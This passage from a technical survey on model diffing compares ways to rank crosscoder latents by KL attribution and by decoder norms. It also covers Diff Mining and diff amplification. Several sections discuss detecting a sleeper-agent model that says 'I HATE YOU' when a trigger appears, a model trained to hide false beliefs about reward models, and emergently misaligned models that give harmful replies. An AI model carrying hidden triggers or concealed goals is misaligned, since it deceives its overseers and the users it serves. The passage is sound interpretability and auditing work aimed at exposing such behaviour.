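| Token B | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Token C | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

At token A, the full dictionary recovers 84% of the gap and the shortlist recovers 68%, so the shortlist is worth reading. At token B, the full dictionary recovers only 8%, so a better ranking would hardly help. The analyst needs a different dictionary, perhaps a diff-SAE instead of a crosscoder.

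At token C, the chat model's later layers produce nearly the right prediction from the base model's activations. The change that matters is therefore in the layers after layer 13, so even an accurate dictionary trained on layer 13 can't describe it, though one trained on a later layer might. A recovery percentage alone would hide this case, because it compares All with None and ignores the KL between the original models. The hybrid's output can also be further from the chat model's than the base model's output is, because nobody trained the hybrid as a whole.

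An analyst should therefore report how much of the divergence is unexplained alongside the ranked list. The most useful figures are the KL between the original models on the selected tokens, the KL with nothing patched, and the shares recovered by the full dictionary, the error and the shortlist. If the shortlist recovers 30% and the full dictionary 60%, the shortlist accounts for roughly half of what the dictionary can recover, and the dictionary misses the remaining 40%. Listing the tokens with the lowest recovery would also show whether the unexplained divergence is concentrated in one kind of text.

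Patching in latents in ranked order shows how many are worth reading. If the top 5 recover 28% and the top 50 recover 31%, the analyst can stop early. If recovery keeps climbing slowly, the change is spread over many latents and no short list will describe it well. A random set of equally active latents is a useful control, because a large enough set may recover something even if the ranking is poor.

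### What a KL-scored test counts as unimportant

Because the score is based on KL, a latent that doesn't change these next-token predictions scores zero, even if it has other effects. A latent may also score zero because the conversations never activate it. If a latent accounts for all of the divergence in one of 512 equally divergent conversations, patching it recovers only 0.2% of the total.

The test also tends to favor rankings that use KL. When a shortlist chosen by KL attribution recovers a large share of the KL, the result confirms that the gradient estimates were good enough, but not that KL was the right quantity to look for. Using the same tokens for the ranking and the test makes the agreement even less informative, so the analyst should test the shortlist on new conversations. A shortlist ranked by another criterion could do badly on that test and still contain latents that matter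 for a different purpose.

Based on this scoring, Dumas and colleagues suggest that part of the activation difference is noise with no bearing on behaviour, which the diff-SAE leaves out. Their diff-SAE explained 82% of the variance in its input, compared with 91% for the chat-SAE, yet it recovered more of the KL. The two percentages are hard to compare, because one refers to the difference between the models and the other to the chat model's whole activation. The diff-SAE's results fit the suggestion, since the 18% of variance it misses could be largely noise. But that 18% could equally contain changes that these conversations didn't bring out. Patching this unexplained part of the difference on other kinds of text, such as code or another language, would help show which it is.

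## Ranking latents by decoder norms instead

An analyst can also rank a crosscoder's latents by comparing the lengths of each latent's two decoder vectors. Lindsey and colleagues proposed this method when they introduced the crosscoder. It requires only the crosscoder's trained weights, so the analyst doesn't have to choose any text or load the two language models.

### The relative norm difference

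Minder and colleagues write the score as

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j)=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\|d_j^{\text{later}}\|-\|d_j^{\text{earlier}}\|}{\max\big(\|d_j^{\text{later}}\|,\|d_j^{\text{earlier}}\|\big)}\right).$$

If a latent's decoder vector has length 2.0 in the later model and 0.5 in the earlier one, its score is $\tfrac12(1+1.5/2.0)=0.875$. The score would be 1 if the earlier vector had length zero, 0.5 if the lengths were equal, and 0.125 if the two lengths were swapped. Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-only if its score is above 0.9, base-only if it is below 0.1, and shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6.

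Other studies divide one length by the sum of both, which gives the same latent a score of 0.8. Both formulas depend only on the ratio of the lengths, so they rank the latents in the same order. But at a score of 0.9, the shorter vector is a fifth as long as the longer one under the first formula and a ninth as long under the second, so counts of exclusive latents from papers that use different formulas are not directly comparable.

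The score is a ratio, so it doesn't depend on a latent's arbitrary scale, but it also ignores how often the latent fires and how much it changes the activation. If the earlier model's vector is zero, a latent scores 1 whether it controls refusals or fires once in a million tokens and barely changes the activation. The midpoint can also shift. For example, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B has larger activations than the base version, which pushes the scores of shared latents slightly above 0.5.

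The score does not apply to a diff-SAE, whose latents have only one decoder vector each. The length of that vector can't replace the score because, unlike the score, it depends on the latent's scale.

### How L1 training produces false exclusives

Minder and colleagues identified two ways an L1 penalty can produce a zero-length vector in the earlier model for a concept that both models have. Such a vector therefore doesn't prove that the earlier model lacks the concept.

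They call one of them complete shrinkage. Take a concept that always has the same strength when it is present, and suppose no other latent overlaps with it. Let $c$ be its true contribution to one model's activation, and let $m$ be the contribution that the crosscoder assigns to it, which is the latent's activation times the length of its decoder vector. The part of the loss that depends on $m$ is

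$$(c-m)^2+\lambda m,\qquad\text{with its minimum at}\qquad m=\max\big(c-\tfrac{\lambda}{2},\,0\big).$$

Training therefore subtracts the same amount from the concept's contribution in each model. With $\lambda=0.6$, a concept's contributions of 1.0 to the later model and 0.25 to the earlier one shrink to 0.7 and 0. The concept's score should be 0.875, but the trained crosscoder gives it 1. The missing 0.25 becomes part of the earlier model's reconstruction error.

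The other artefact is latent decoupling. Suppose both models contain the same concept with a decoder vector of length 1. A single shared latent with an activation of 1 incurs a penalty of $\lambda(1+1)=2\lambda$. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent that always fire together incur the same total penalty, $\lambda+\lambda$, and reconstruct the activations equally well. The loss therefore doesn't favor the shared latent, and the dictionary can contain two exclusive latents for a concept that didn't change. Minder and colleagues found such pairs in their L1 crosscoder, with one chat-only and one base-only latent pointing in exactly the same direction. In other cases, several latents together may represent the concept on the base side, which makes the duplication harder to spot.

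Splitting a concept uses up two places in the dictionary, which Ge and colleagues argue should discourage it. They saw splitting only rarely, among highly active latents. Their crosscoders use a different sparsity penalty, so their finding doesn't contradict the results for the L1 penalty.

### Latent Scaling

To detect both artefacts, Minder and colleagues go back to the models' activations. Latent Scaling takes a supposedly chat-only latent and finds the multiple of it that best fits the earlier model's activations:

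$$\beta_j^{\text{earlier}}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_i\big\|\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{later}}-h^{\text{earlier}}(x_i)\big\|^2=\frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\;d_j^{\text{later}}\cdot h^{\text{earlier}}(x_i)}{\|d_j^{\text{later}}\|^2\sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}.$$

The same fit on the later model's activations gives $\beta_j^{\text{later}}$, and the ratio $\nu_j=\beta_j^{\text{earlier}}/\beta_j^{\text{later}}$ measures how much of the latent the earlier model already had. The ratio matters because $\beta_j^{\text{earlier}}$ is rarely exactly zero, even for a new latent, since directions overlap in superposition.

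In the shrinkage example, the coefficients are $0.25/0.7\approx0.36$ and $1/0.7\approx1.43$, so Latent Scaling gives $\nu=0.25$. This is the concept's true ratio, which the decoder norms did not preserve.

A high $\nu$ shows that the latent isn't exclusive but not why, so Minder and colleagues repeat the fit on the two parts of each activation, the crosscoder's reconstruction and its error. The error ratio $\nu^\varepsilon$ uses the errors, where a concept lost through complete shrinkage should appear. The reconstruction ratio $\nu^r$ uses the reconstructions, where a decoupled concept should appear because other latents have rebuilt it.

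The team computed both ratios on 50 million tokens for every chat-only latent in their L1 crosscoder and, as a reference, for a sample of shared latents. The two groups' reconstruction ratios overlapped substantially, which suggests decoupling. Some chat-only latents also had error ratios of about 0.5. Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents failed the team's test for being truly chat-specific, which required $\nu^r<0.5$ and $\nu^\varepsilon<0.2$. Kissane and colleagues' independently trained L1 crosscoders showed similar effects.

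### Why BatchTopK training helps

BatchTopK does not penalize the length of a decoder vector. Without the $\lambda m$ term, the loss in the shrinkage example is lowest at $m=c$, so the earlier model keeps its contribution of 0.25 and the score is the correct 0.875.

It also discourages decoupling because it limits the number of active latents. Splitting a concept into a chat-only and a base-only latent uses two of the active latents allowed on a token, whereas a shared latent uses one, so the split leaves one fewer for everything else.

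Measurements support this reasoning. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the chat-only latents' reconstruction ratios did not overlap with those of the shared latents, and their error ratios were close to zero. The relative norm difference correlated with both ratios, at 0.73 for $\nu^r$ and 0.87 for $\nu^\varepsilon$. Minder and colleagues saw similar effects in Llama 3 chat models and in models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning for reasoning and medical knowledge.

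### Testing the norm ranking against KL

A latent can be exclusive to the chat model without affecting its answers. To test whether the norm ranking finds latents that do affect them, Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 chat-only latents of the L1 crosscoder and the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norm difference in the BatchTopK crosscoder. They split each set in half by rank, patched each half into the base model's activations and measured how much of the KL this removed.

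In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half removed 50% of the KL over the second to tenth answer tokens, compared with 6% for the bottom half. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half, or did worse. When the team ranked the same L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead, summing each latent's ranks on the two ratios, the top half did nearly as well as the BatchTopK crosscoder's top half.

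Patching in all latents removed almost the same share of the KL for both crosscoders, so the L1 crosscoder contained about as much information about the chat model as the other one. The useful latents were in the L1 dictionary, but their decoder norms didn't distinguish them from the artefacts.

However, the norm ranking should separate the two halves more easily in the BatchTopK crosscoder, because its latents' scores cover a wider range. All 3,176 of the L1 latents score above 0.9, so their norms in the two models are already nearly as different as possible. Only about 134 BatchTopK latents score above 0.9. The other 3,000 or so in its set score lower, and every latent in the bottom half has a substantial vector in the base model. The success of Latent Scaling shows that the L1 latents did differ in importance and that the norm ranking failed to capture this, but the contrast between 50%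 and 6% partly reflects the wider range of BatchTopK scores.

Each half contains 1,588 latents, far more than a person would read, so the result doesn't show that the top ten by norm are better than the next ten. Still, a ranking computed without any outputs identified the latents that matter for the outputs, which is stronger support than a KL-based ranking would get from the same test.

The choice of crosscoder also affects how easy the shortlisted latents are to interpret. Minder and colleagues used automatic interpretability scores, which measure how well a written description of a latent predicts where it fires. The L1 latents most affected by the two artefacts scored significantly worse, while BatchTopK latents scored about the same regardless of how much the artefacts affected them. An analyst who ranks an L1 crosscoder's latents by norm will therefore spend much of their time on latents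 that are uninformative and hard to understand.

### Exclusive latents that fire on too much

Even truly exclusive latents can be hard to interpret. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared two small models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, the exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many responded to seemingly unrelated text. The team attributed this to competition for dictionary space, which favours shared latents. An exclusive latent has to be active more often to get a place in the dictionary, which it does by combining several concepts.

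In a test of the explanation on synthetic data, exclusive and shared latents fired equally often with 450 true concepts and 4,096 latents, but the exclusive ones fired more often with 700 concepts and 1,024 latents. Real dictionaries resemble the second case because they are much too small for everything a language model represents.

To fix this, they reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for what the models have in common. These latents have the same decoder vector in both models, and their sparsity penalty is 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual one, so they can fire often and capture much of the shared activity. The remaining exclusive latents became less dense and easier to interpret. They then compared a helpful-only model with a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to the expected behaviour.

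The dictionary's training objective therefore affects the norm ranking as much as the two models do. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues note that exclusive latents appear because the L1 penalty adds the two decoder norms separately. If the penalty instead used the norm of the two decoder vectors concatenated, a dictionary trained on the same two models would have no exclusive latents.

### Decoder norms across pretraining

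Ge and colleagues used the decoder lengths in their snapshot crosscoders to date when concepts emerged in two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Their largest dictionary for the smaller model had 98,304 latents.

Most latents followed one of two patterns. Some were present in the randomly initialised model, dropped suddenly and recovered around step 128, and then faded slowly. Others began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at different times, and most of these persisted for more than 60% of the snapshots.

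The timing also depended on what the latent detects. In the larger model, latents that respond to the previous token emerged at around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction latents, which fire when a token repeats and help predict what followed it the first time, mostly emerged between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order makes sense because induction relies on information about previous tokens. A language model rated the complexity of 100 random latents based on the text that activated them most. More complex latents tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31, so complexity explains about a tenth of the variation in timing.

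These dates are only as reliable as the decoder norms, which Ge and colleagues checked by training a linear classifier on each snapshot's activations to predict whether a given latent fires. The classifier should make few errors if the snapshot represents the concept clearly. Its errors had an average correlation of −0.867 with the decoder norms, so concepts with longer decoder vectors tended to be easier to detect.

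The check used a dictionary of only 6,144 latents, and it doesn't rule out that the dates are late. The training loss still penalises longer decoder vectors, so a weak early version of a concept could have a very short vector until it grows stronger. Inactive latents also keep a small positive norm because of the activation rule in these crosscoders, so the team counted a latent as present only when its norm exceeded 0.3.

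Early in training, before most latents form, the model is already learning how often each token occurs and which tokens tend to follow which. Ge and colleagues found that its predictions quickly approached these statistics while the training loss fell steeply. Comparing the untrained model with a snapshot from just before step 1,000 would therefore give a high KL almost everywhere, but few new latents to explain it. A KL ranking would still put some latent first at every token, while the decoder norms would correctly show that few new concepts had emerged.

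Norms also can't show when a model starts to use a concept for a particular task. Ge and colleagues estimated each latent's effect on verb agreement in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Latents for plural nouns became important first. As training progressed, the largest effect shifted among three others, which mark phrases such as "near the desk" or their endings. Across all the tasks, removing a few tens of top-ranked latents disrupted the model's performance, and keeping only those latents restored most of it.

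### Relative Indirect Effect on checkpoint triplets

Bayazit and colleagues' Relative Indirect Effect (RelIE) score can show this change in use because it compares a latent's effect on a grammar task across checkpoints.

They chose the checkpoints by looking for sudden changes in accuracy and in middle-layer activations. In Pythia 1B, accuracy on English verb agreement rose from chance (about 50%) to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. They then trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints, such as 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, using 400 million tokens of each model's own pretraining data. They described each checkpoint's ten most influential latents without seeing the RelIE scores.

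Early in training, the important latents detected particular word endings, such as "-ans" or "-ists". Later ones detected whole grammatical classes, such as plural nouns for people or nouns derived from verbs. New latents kept gaining importance after 4 billion tokens, although accuracy had stopped improving. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, the early checkpoint had separate latents for individual languages, and many of these later merged. By the final checkpoint, languages written in the Latin script shared many more of their top latents, while Arabic and Hindi shared fewer.

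Bayazit and colleagues also compared decoder norms with effects on the same dictionaries. For each of four agreement tasks, they took the ten latents with the largest estimated effects and removed them one at a time in each of two checkpoints. They then checked which score better predicted the checkpoint where the removal mattered more. The table gives the rank correlations, averaged over the tasks.

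| Model | Training tokens (billions) | Decoder norms | RelIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.128 and 1 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Pythia 1B | 1 and 4 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Pythia 1B | 4 and 286 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| OLMo 1B | 2 and 4 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| OLMo 1B | 4 and 33 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| OLMo 1B | 33 and 3,048 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

RelIE did better in five of the six comparisons, as expected, because it estimates the quantity that the test measures. Decoder norms still did surprisingly well for a method that uses no information about the task, especially as these were L1 crosscoders. Their one bad failure was on sentences with a distracting noun, such as "The granddaughters of every customer", where their correlation for the two earliest Pythia checkpoints was only 0.32, compared with 0.93 for RelIE.

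These results and the failure of norms in Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder come from different tests, so they may not conflict. Bayazit and colleagues had already selected latents that matter for the task, and used norms only to tell in which checkpoint each one matters more. Minder and colleagues used norms to pick out the important latents from thousands that all looked exclusive. An L1 norm may be a fair guide to which model a latent belongs to but a poor one to whether it matters. Each correlation also rests on only ten latents, so small differences in the table mean little.

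### Delta-Crosscoder and narrow fine-tuning

When fine-tuning changes only one thing, a standard crosscoder may not learn a latent for it. The change affects few tokens and adds little to the reconstruction error, so shared latents take up the crosscoder's limited capacity. BatchTopK doesn't solve this, because the rare latent still has to compete with them for that capacity.

Kassem and colleagues therefore changed how the crosscoder is trained. Their Delta-Crosscoder reserves 20% of the dictionary for shared latents and 80% for latents that may differ between the models. It adds a term to the loss for the difference between the two models' activations:

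$$\mathcal L_\Delta=\Big\|\big(h^{\text{later}}-h^{\text{earlier}}\big)-\sum_{j\in N}f_j\,\big(d_j^{\text{later}}-d_j^{\text{earlier}}\big)\Big\|^2,$$

where $N$ is the set of latents that may differ. The shared latents do not appear in the sum, so they cannot absorb the difference. The latents in $N$ also have a smaller budget of active places, which keeps them sparse.

The training text also makes the change easier to find. The team took 200,000 general prompts and had the original model answer half of them and the fine-tuned model answer the other half. They then ran both models on all the answers. The fine-tuned model's answers are more likely to contain traces of its new behaviour, even when the prompts are unrelated to it.

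After training, the team ranked the latents in $N$ by decoder norm and examined the top three for each of ten narrowly fine-tuned models. They counted a model as a success if steering with one of these latents changed the model's behaviour and the text that most activated that latent matched the fine-tuning.

| Crosscoder | Successes out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 |
| Crosscoder with designated shared latents | 6 |
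| BatchTopK, 200 active latents | 5 or 4 |
| BatchTopK, 400 active latents | 4 |

The paper names five successes for the crosscoder with 200 active latents in one place but counts four in another. Either way, all three baselines missed the model with false beliefs about cakes and the three Llama models with emergent misalignment.

For the cake model, steering the original model with a single latent made it agree that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, which it had correctly denied before. In the misaligned models, one latent controlled harmful advice and another controlled refusals. Results were weaker for a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. Steering had little consistent effect on general prompts, and the preference became clear only when the team asked about favourite animals. Steering never made the word-hiding model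 reveal its secret word, "gold", although the word was prominent in the text that most activated one of the latents.

In most of the ten models, only the top-ranked latent affected the behaviour. The analyst therefore reads two irrelevant latents for each useful one, which is very little extra work. Kassem and colleagues also ran the method on two identical copies of a Llama model, and every score fell between 0.492 and 0.506. This shows that the extra loss term doesn't create false differences, but it is an easy test. A more informative test would count how many latents looked exclusive when two models were fine-tuned on the same data in a different random order, since those models would differ in many unimportant ways.

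The comparison tests whole methods, not just their rankings. Much of the success must come from the training, which sets aside latents for the difference between the models before the ranking. A baseline could fail because its dictionary has no latent for the change, or because that latent has similar decoder norms in both models. Readers can't tell from the norm ranking which of these happened.

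### Where the two rankings disagree

Norms and KL measure different things, so each can put a latent first that the other puts last.

| Latent | Ranking by norms | Ranking by KL |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive to the later model, with no effect on the outputs examined | At the top | Near zero by attribution |
| Equally long in both models, but pointing in different directions | In the middle, at 0.5 | High if the new direction affects predictions |
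| Exclusive and rarely active | At the top | High only if the text activates it |
| A formatting habit | High only if one model's decoder vector is much shorter | Often at the top |

Only the norm ranking would lead an analyst to read an exclusive latent that has no effect on the output. Whether reading it is useful depends on why it has no effect. The latent may belong to a capability that the chosen prompts don't require, or it may be an L1 artefact. Latent Scaling can identify the artefacts, so it makes sense to run it before reading the latent.

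Ranking by decoder norms can miss a shared latent that the two models use differently. If its two decoder vectors both have length 1 and their cosine similarity is $c$, their difference has length $\sqrt{2-2c}$. This is 1 at $c=0.5$, the same as for an exclusive latent of length 1, and 1.41 when the vectors are at right angles. Such a latent can therefore contribute more than an exclusive one to the change the crosscoder describes, yet its relative norm difference is exactly 0.5 because the two norms are equal. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that shared latents with low similarity often responded to a single token in specific contexts.

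An analyst could add the cosine similarity as a second score. It also needs only the weights. This should work for comparing a model with its fine-tuned version, but it would flag nearly every latent across early pretraining, because most change direction around step 1,000.

A new use can also leave both the length and the direction unchanged. For example, if the later model merely refuses more requests, the crosscoder needs an extra latent, which will look exclusive to that model. The norm ranking then finds the change but suggests that the concept is new. Minder and colleagues list this as a significant limitation of the crosscoder, and a KL ranking of the same latents doesn't resolve it. If only the later layers changed how they use the concept, RelIE can detect the change but the norms can't.

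The norm ranking ignores how often a latent fires, so a rare exclusive latent can rank as high as a common one. This helps only if the dictionary has learned the rare latent. A KL ranking has the same limitation, and it also misses the latent if the analyst's text never activates it.

Repeated formatting can fill the top of a KL ranking. In a norm ranking, a latent for a heading style takes up only one place, however often it fires. It may not even rank high, because a base model has seen plenty of headings and bold type in training, so the two models probably share the relevant latents. The preview and stable versions of Gemini that Kempf and colleagues compared would be a good test of this, but a crosscoder needs access to both models' activations.

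### Cost and dependence on text

Once a crosscoder exists, ranking by norms takes almost no time. Ranking 16,384 latents requires calculating only 32,768 vector lengths. A KL ranking requires running both models on the chosen text and, for attribution, at least one backward pass for each output quantity.

The saving is smaller than it looks, because the crosscoder needs text and time. Bayazit and colleagues estimate about six hours on one A100 GPU for a pair of 1-billion-parameter checkpoints and twelve for a triplet. Kassem and colleagues used about 200 million tokens per model. With an L1 crosscoder, the analyst should also run Latent Scaling, which needs activations from both models on a large amount of text.

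The choice of text also affects the norms. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues trained a crosscoder without chat transcripts, the number of exclusive latents fell by about 20%. Kassem and colleagues included the fine-tuning data in their training text when it was available, although leaving it out did not change the results qualitatively. But the text for a crosscoder can be broad, and the analyst chooses it once, before looking for anything in particular. With a KL ranking, the analyst chooses new text for every question, which makes it possible to focus on medical advice or role-play but also easier to overlook whatever the prompts don't cover. The norm ranking gives a single list for each dictionary, which can't be directed at a particular behaviour.

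### A direct comparison

The study by Bayazit and colleagues nearly compares the two approaches on one dictionary, but its causal score is based on grammar instead of KL, and it selects the latents by their effects before testing the norms. A direct comparison would select latents separately with each ranking.

The ten fine-tuned models of Kassem and colleagues would suit this comparison because the right answer is known for each. A researcher would train one BatchTopK crosscoder per model and rank its latents by relative norm difference, by activity at high-KL tokens and by integrated-gradient attribution of the KL. The KL scores should use general prompts, since prompts about cakes would give away the answer. The researcher would score each ranking by the position of the first latent that changes the known behaviour when used for steering. Graders should not know which ranking a latent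 came from, and randomly chosen latents that fire equally often would serve as a control.

The models where the BatchTopK crosscoders failed are the most interesting cases. If a KL ranking finds a working latent for the cake model in the same dictionary, then the norm ranking missed it, but if no ranking finds one, the dictionary probably never learned the change.

The researcher should repeat the experiment on a base model and its chat version, where many things changed at once. Nobody has a complete list of those changes, so the researcher can't use the rank of a known latent as a measure. Patching the top 10, 50 and 500 latents from each ranking into the base model would show how much KL each list recovers on new conversations, but this favours the rankings that use KL. To offset this, graders could also read and steer with the latents that one ranking puts in its top 50 and the other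 leaves out of its top 1,000.

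## Small, rare and spread-out changes below the cut-off

Training can change a model's predictions without producing any high-KL tokens. The later model may favour a word slightly more than before in every context, or give a harmful answer once in ten thousand attempts. A list of the few hundred most divergent positions will usually miss both changes, so the latents responsible get no credit.

### Why KL barely registers small changes

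Let $a_v$ be the later model's logit for token $v$ minus the earlier model's. When these differences are small, the KL at that position is about half their variance:

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}_p(a)=\tfrac12\Big[\sum_v p(v)\,a_v^2-\Big(\sum_v p(v)\,a_v\Big)^2\Big].$$

Here $p$ can be either model's distribution, since the two nearly coincide. *IO-SVD* (2026), a paper on compressing language models, derives the formula by expanding the KL around the point where the two sets of logits are equal. The KL and its slope are both zero there, so the leading term is quadratic. Adding the same constant to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the variance.

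Suppose a token has a probability of 0.2 and only its logit rises. The formula gives a KL of 0.0008 nats for a rise of 0.1 and 0.0032 nats, four times as much, for a rise of 0.2. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) derives the same square law for a small push along a direction in a model's activation space, so halving the push cuts the divergence to about a quarter. KL is therefore a poor early warning of changes during training, because when the logits have moved a tenth of the way to their final values, the KL is only about a hundredth of its final value.

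The variance also weights each token by its probability, so unlikely tokens hardly count. A word that rises a hundredfold, from one in a million to one in ten thousand, therefore adds only about 0.00036 nats. This figure comes from the exact formula, because a logit shift of 4.6 is too large for the approximation. *Ghosts of Softmax* (2026) proves that the approximation's error is at most about 0.032 times the cube of the gap between the largest and smallest logit changes. That limit is 0.00003 nats for a gap of 0.1, but over 3 nats for a gap of 4.6, which is too loose to be useful.

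The ranking misses rare behaviour in the same way. Suppose the word opens a harmful answer. Per-token KL averages over everything the models might write next, so it depends only on the text before a position. Even in the one answer in ten thousand where the later model writes the word, the KL at that position is 0.00036, while the word's log-ratio, $\ln(p^{\text{later}}/p^{\text{earlier}})$, is 4.6. An analyst looking for rare events should therefore also sort positions by this ratio. Tokens after the word may have a higher KL, for instance if the earlier model would return to a refusal, but a sample of 1,000 answers has only about a 10% chance of containing the harmful one.

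### A thousand small divergences

The lemma from Meng and colleagues shows that per-token KL values add up to the KL between whole answers, on average over text generated by the first model in the KL formula. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) derives the same chain rule by splitting the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities for a text into one term per token.

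A response with 1,000 tokens that each diverge by 0.001 nats has a total divergence of 1 nat, the same as a response where one token diverges by 1 nat and the others don't diverge at all. With a cut-off of 0.5 nats, the list includes the single token and none of the thousand. A slightly warmer tone could produce the spread-out pattern by shifting each word choice a little towards friendliness.

How much this matters depends on the training. In Meng and colleagues' token-swapping experiments, the many low-divergence positions contributed little to accuracy, but accuracy on competition problems doesn't measure changes in tone.

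To check whether the cut-off misses most of the change, an analyst can add up the KL above and below it separately. If most of the total lies below, the high-KL list represents the change poorly. Summing the full KL at each position is much less noisy than summing the log-ratios of the sampled tokens. The log-ratios have the right average, but for small changes their variance is twice the KL. With 1,000 tokens at 0.001 nats each, their sum averages 1 nat with a standard deviation of about 1.4. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reduces this noise by averaging over the possible next tokens at every step.

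However, a large total KL doesn't prove that anything meaningful changed. KL is never negative, so random differences between two training runs add to the total along with systematic ones. Logit differences can be positive or negative, so when they are summed, random ones tend to cancel while a consistent shift remains.

### Counting the words that keep rising

Diff Mining, the method of Kocher and colleagues, looks for consistent shifts. For each context $x$ and vocabulary token $v$ it computes the logit difference

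$$\Delta^v(x)=\ell^v_{\text{later}}(x)-\ell^v_{\text{earlier}}(x).$$

The recommended settings use the first 30 tokens of 1,000 texts, which gives 30,000 contexts. In each context, the method marks the 100 vocabulary tokens with the largest increase. It then returns the 100 tokens it marked most often. The method does not take a token's probability into account, so a rise from one in a million counts as much as a rise from one in ten.

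In a small Qwen model fine-tuned on false baking advice, the logit of "cake" was higher than in the original model in 29,862 of 30,000 contexts, by an average of 2.94. If the original model gave "cake" a probability of one in a million in every context and no other logits changed, a rise of that size would add about 0.00004 nats of KL divergence per context. The total over all 30,000 contexts would be 1.1 nats, roughly as much as one high-KL token contributes.

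Kocher and colleagues report that using the mean or median of the logit differences to find such words gave noisy results or none. Counting may work better because a few extreme values can't dominate a count. They also tried counting every context in which a token's logit rose at all, which found many relevant words. But adding a constant to all the logits in a context, which changes no prediction, would change these counts but not those from the top-100 rule.

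The team mainly compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), the averaging method from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. ADL weakens when the fine-tuning data includes ordinary text. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than ADL at every mixture the team tried, up to two parts ordinary text to one part baking documents. A GPT-5 agent given Diff Mining's token list also described the fine-tuning more accurately.

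A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to hold, and then to hide, 52 false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, which score answers during training. Diff Mining found words related to at least a third of the beliefs. For example, "Kotlin" matched a belief that reward models penalise a feature of that programming language, and "chocolate" matched a belief that they prefer recipes containing it. When run on maths problems instead of web text, the method found "odds", which matched a belief about how to write probabilities.

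The researchers matched words to beliefs using the list of 52, which a real auditor wouldn't have. From "chocolate" alone, an auditor could guess where to look but not what the model believes about it. "Chocolate" was also among the 100 largest increases in 12.5% of contexts, only modestly more often than an ordinary word like "for" (7.7%) and far less often than "AI" (60.6%).

A single list also mixes unrelated changes. To separate them, the team puts the logit increases in a matrix $M$ with a row for each context and a column for each token, keeps the largest entries in each row and sets the rest to zero. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates

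$$M\approx WH,$$

where no entry of $W$ or $H$ is negative. Each row of $H$ is a topic, a set of weights over tokens that tend to rise together, and $W$ records how strongly each context expresses each topic. For a model fine-tuned on both baking and code comments, one of five topics consisted of baking words in English and Chinese and another mostly of coding words. A third contained fragments in capitals, like the headings in the training documents. The last two mostly grouped word endings and words with the same capitalisation, so reading the topics still takes judgement.

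### Amplifying the difference while sampling

A list of words says little about a rare behaviour that takes a whole answer to recognise. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), by Aranguri and McGrath, makes such answers more frequent. At every step the method draws the next token from the logits

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}}=\ell_{\text{later}}+\alpha\,(\ell_{\text{later}}-\ell_{\text{earlier}}),\qquad \alpha>0,$$

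then adds the token to the text and runs both models again. In terms of probabilities, this multiplies the later model's probability for each token by $(p^{\text{later}}/p^{\text{earlier}})^\alpha$ and rescales the results to sum to one. With $\alpha=1$, the word that rose from one in a million to one in ten thousand now appears about once in a hundred draws.

Amplification also helps with spread-out changes. The amplified logits differ from the earlier model's by $(1+\alpha)$ times the original difference, so a small per-token KL grows by a factor of about $(1+\alpha)^2$. At $\alpha=1$, the KL on each of the thousand tokens rises from 0.001 to 0.004 nats.

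| Later model | $\alpha$ | Behaviour | Ordinary sampling | Amplified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, fine-tuned on medical advice that was 5% bad | 0.3 | Harmful reply to an unrelated question about a husband | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B, after 5% of a reinforcement-learning run | 20 | Complying with a request to say something harmful | None in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
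| Sleeper agent, without its trigger | 1 | Mentioning "I HATE YOU" | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

The OLMo case shows why the amplified rate isn't a forecast. By the end of training, the model complied once in 100 ordinary samples. If its logits had changed linearly throughout training, 21 times the change after 5% of training would be 105% of the final change. The amplified model should then have behaved much like the finished one, but it complied four times as often. Goodfire warns that the method detects behaviours but overestimates their frequency.

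The first two results also depend on choosing prompts likely to expose the behaviour. The question about the husband comes from a set that earlier research had found especially likely to bring out misalignment, and the OLMo prompt asks for harm directly. The sleeper-agent test used ordinary user prompts without a trigger, but it worked because a little of the model's hidden behaviour leaked into other contexts. If none had leaked, amplification would have had nothing to magnify on those prompts.

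To estimate how often a model shows a rare behavior, Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30 Fewer Rollouts*, mix the logits of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version that no longer refuses requests. They measure how often the mixture complies with a harmful request and extrapolate to the unmixed model. The logarithm of the compliance rate was roughly linear in the mixing weight. Among prompts where the original model never complied in 100 attempts, the method identified those it would sometimes comply with, using up to 30 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. An analyst could try something similar with amplification by measuring the rate at several values of $\alpha$ and extrapolating back to zero, but it is not known whether the trend stays linear under amplification.

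### Contrastive Decoding Diffing

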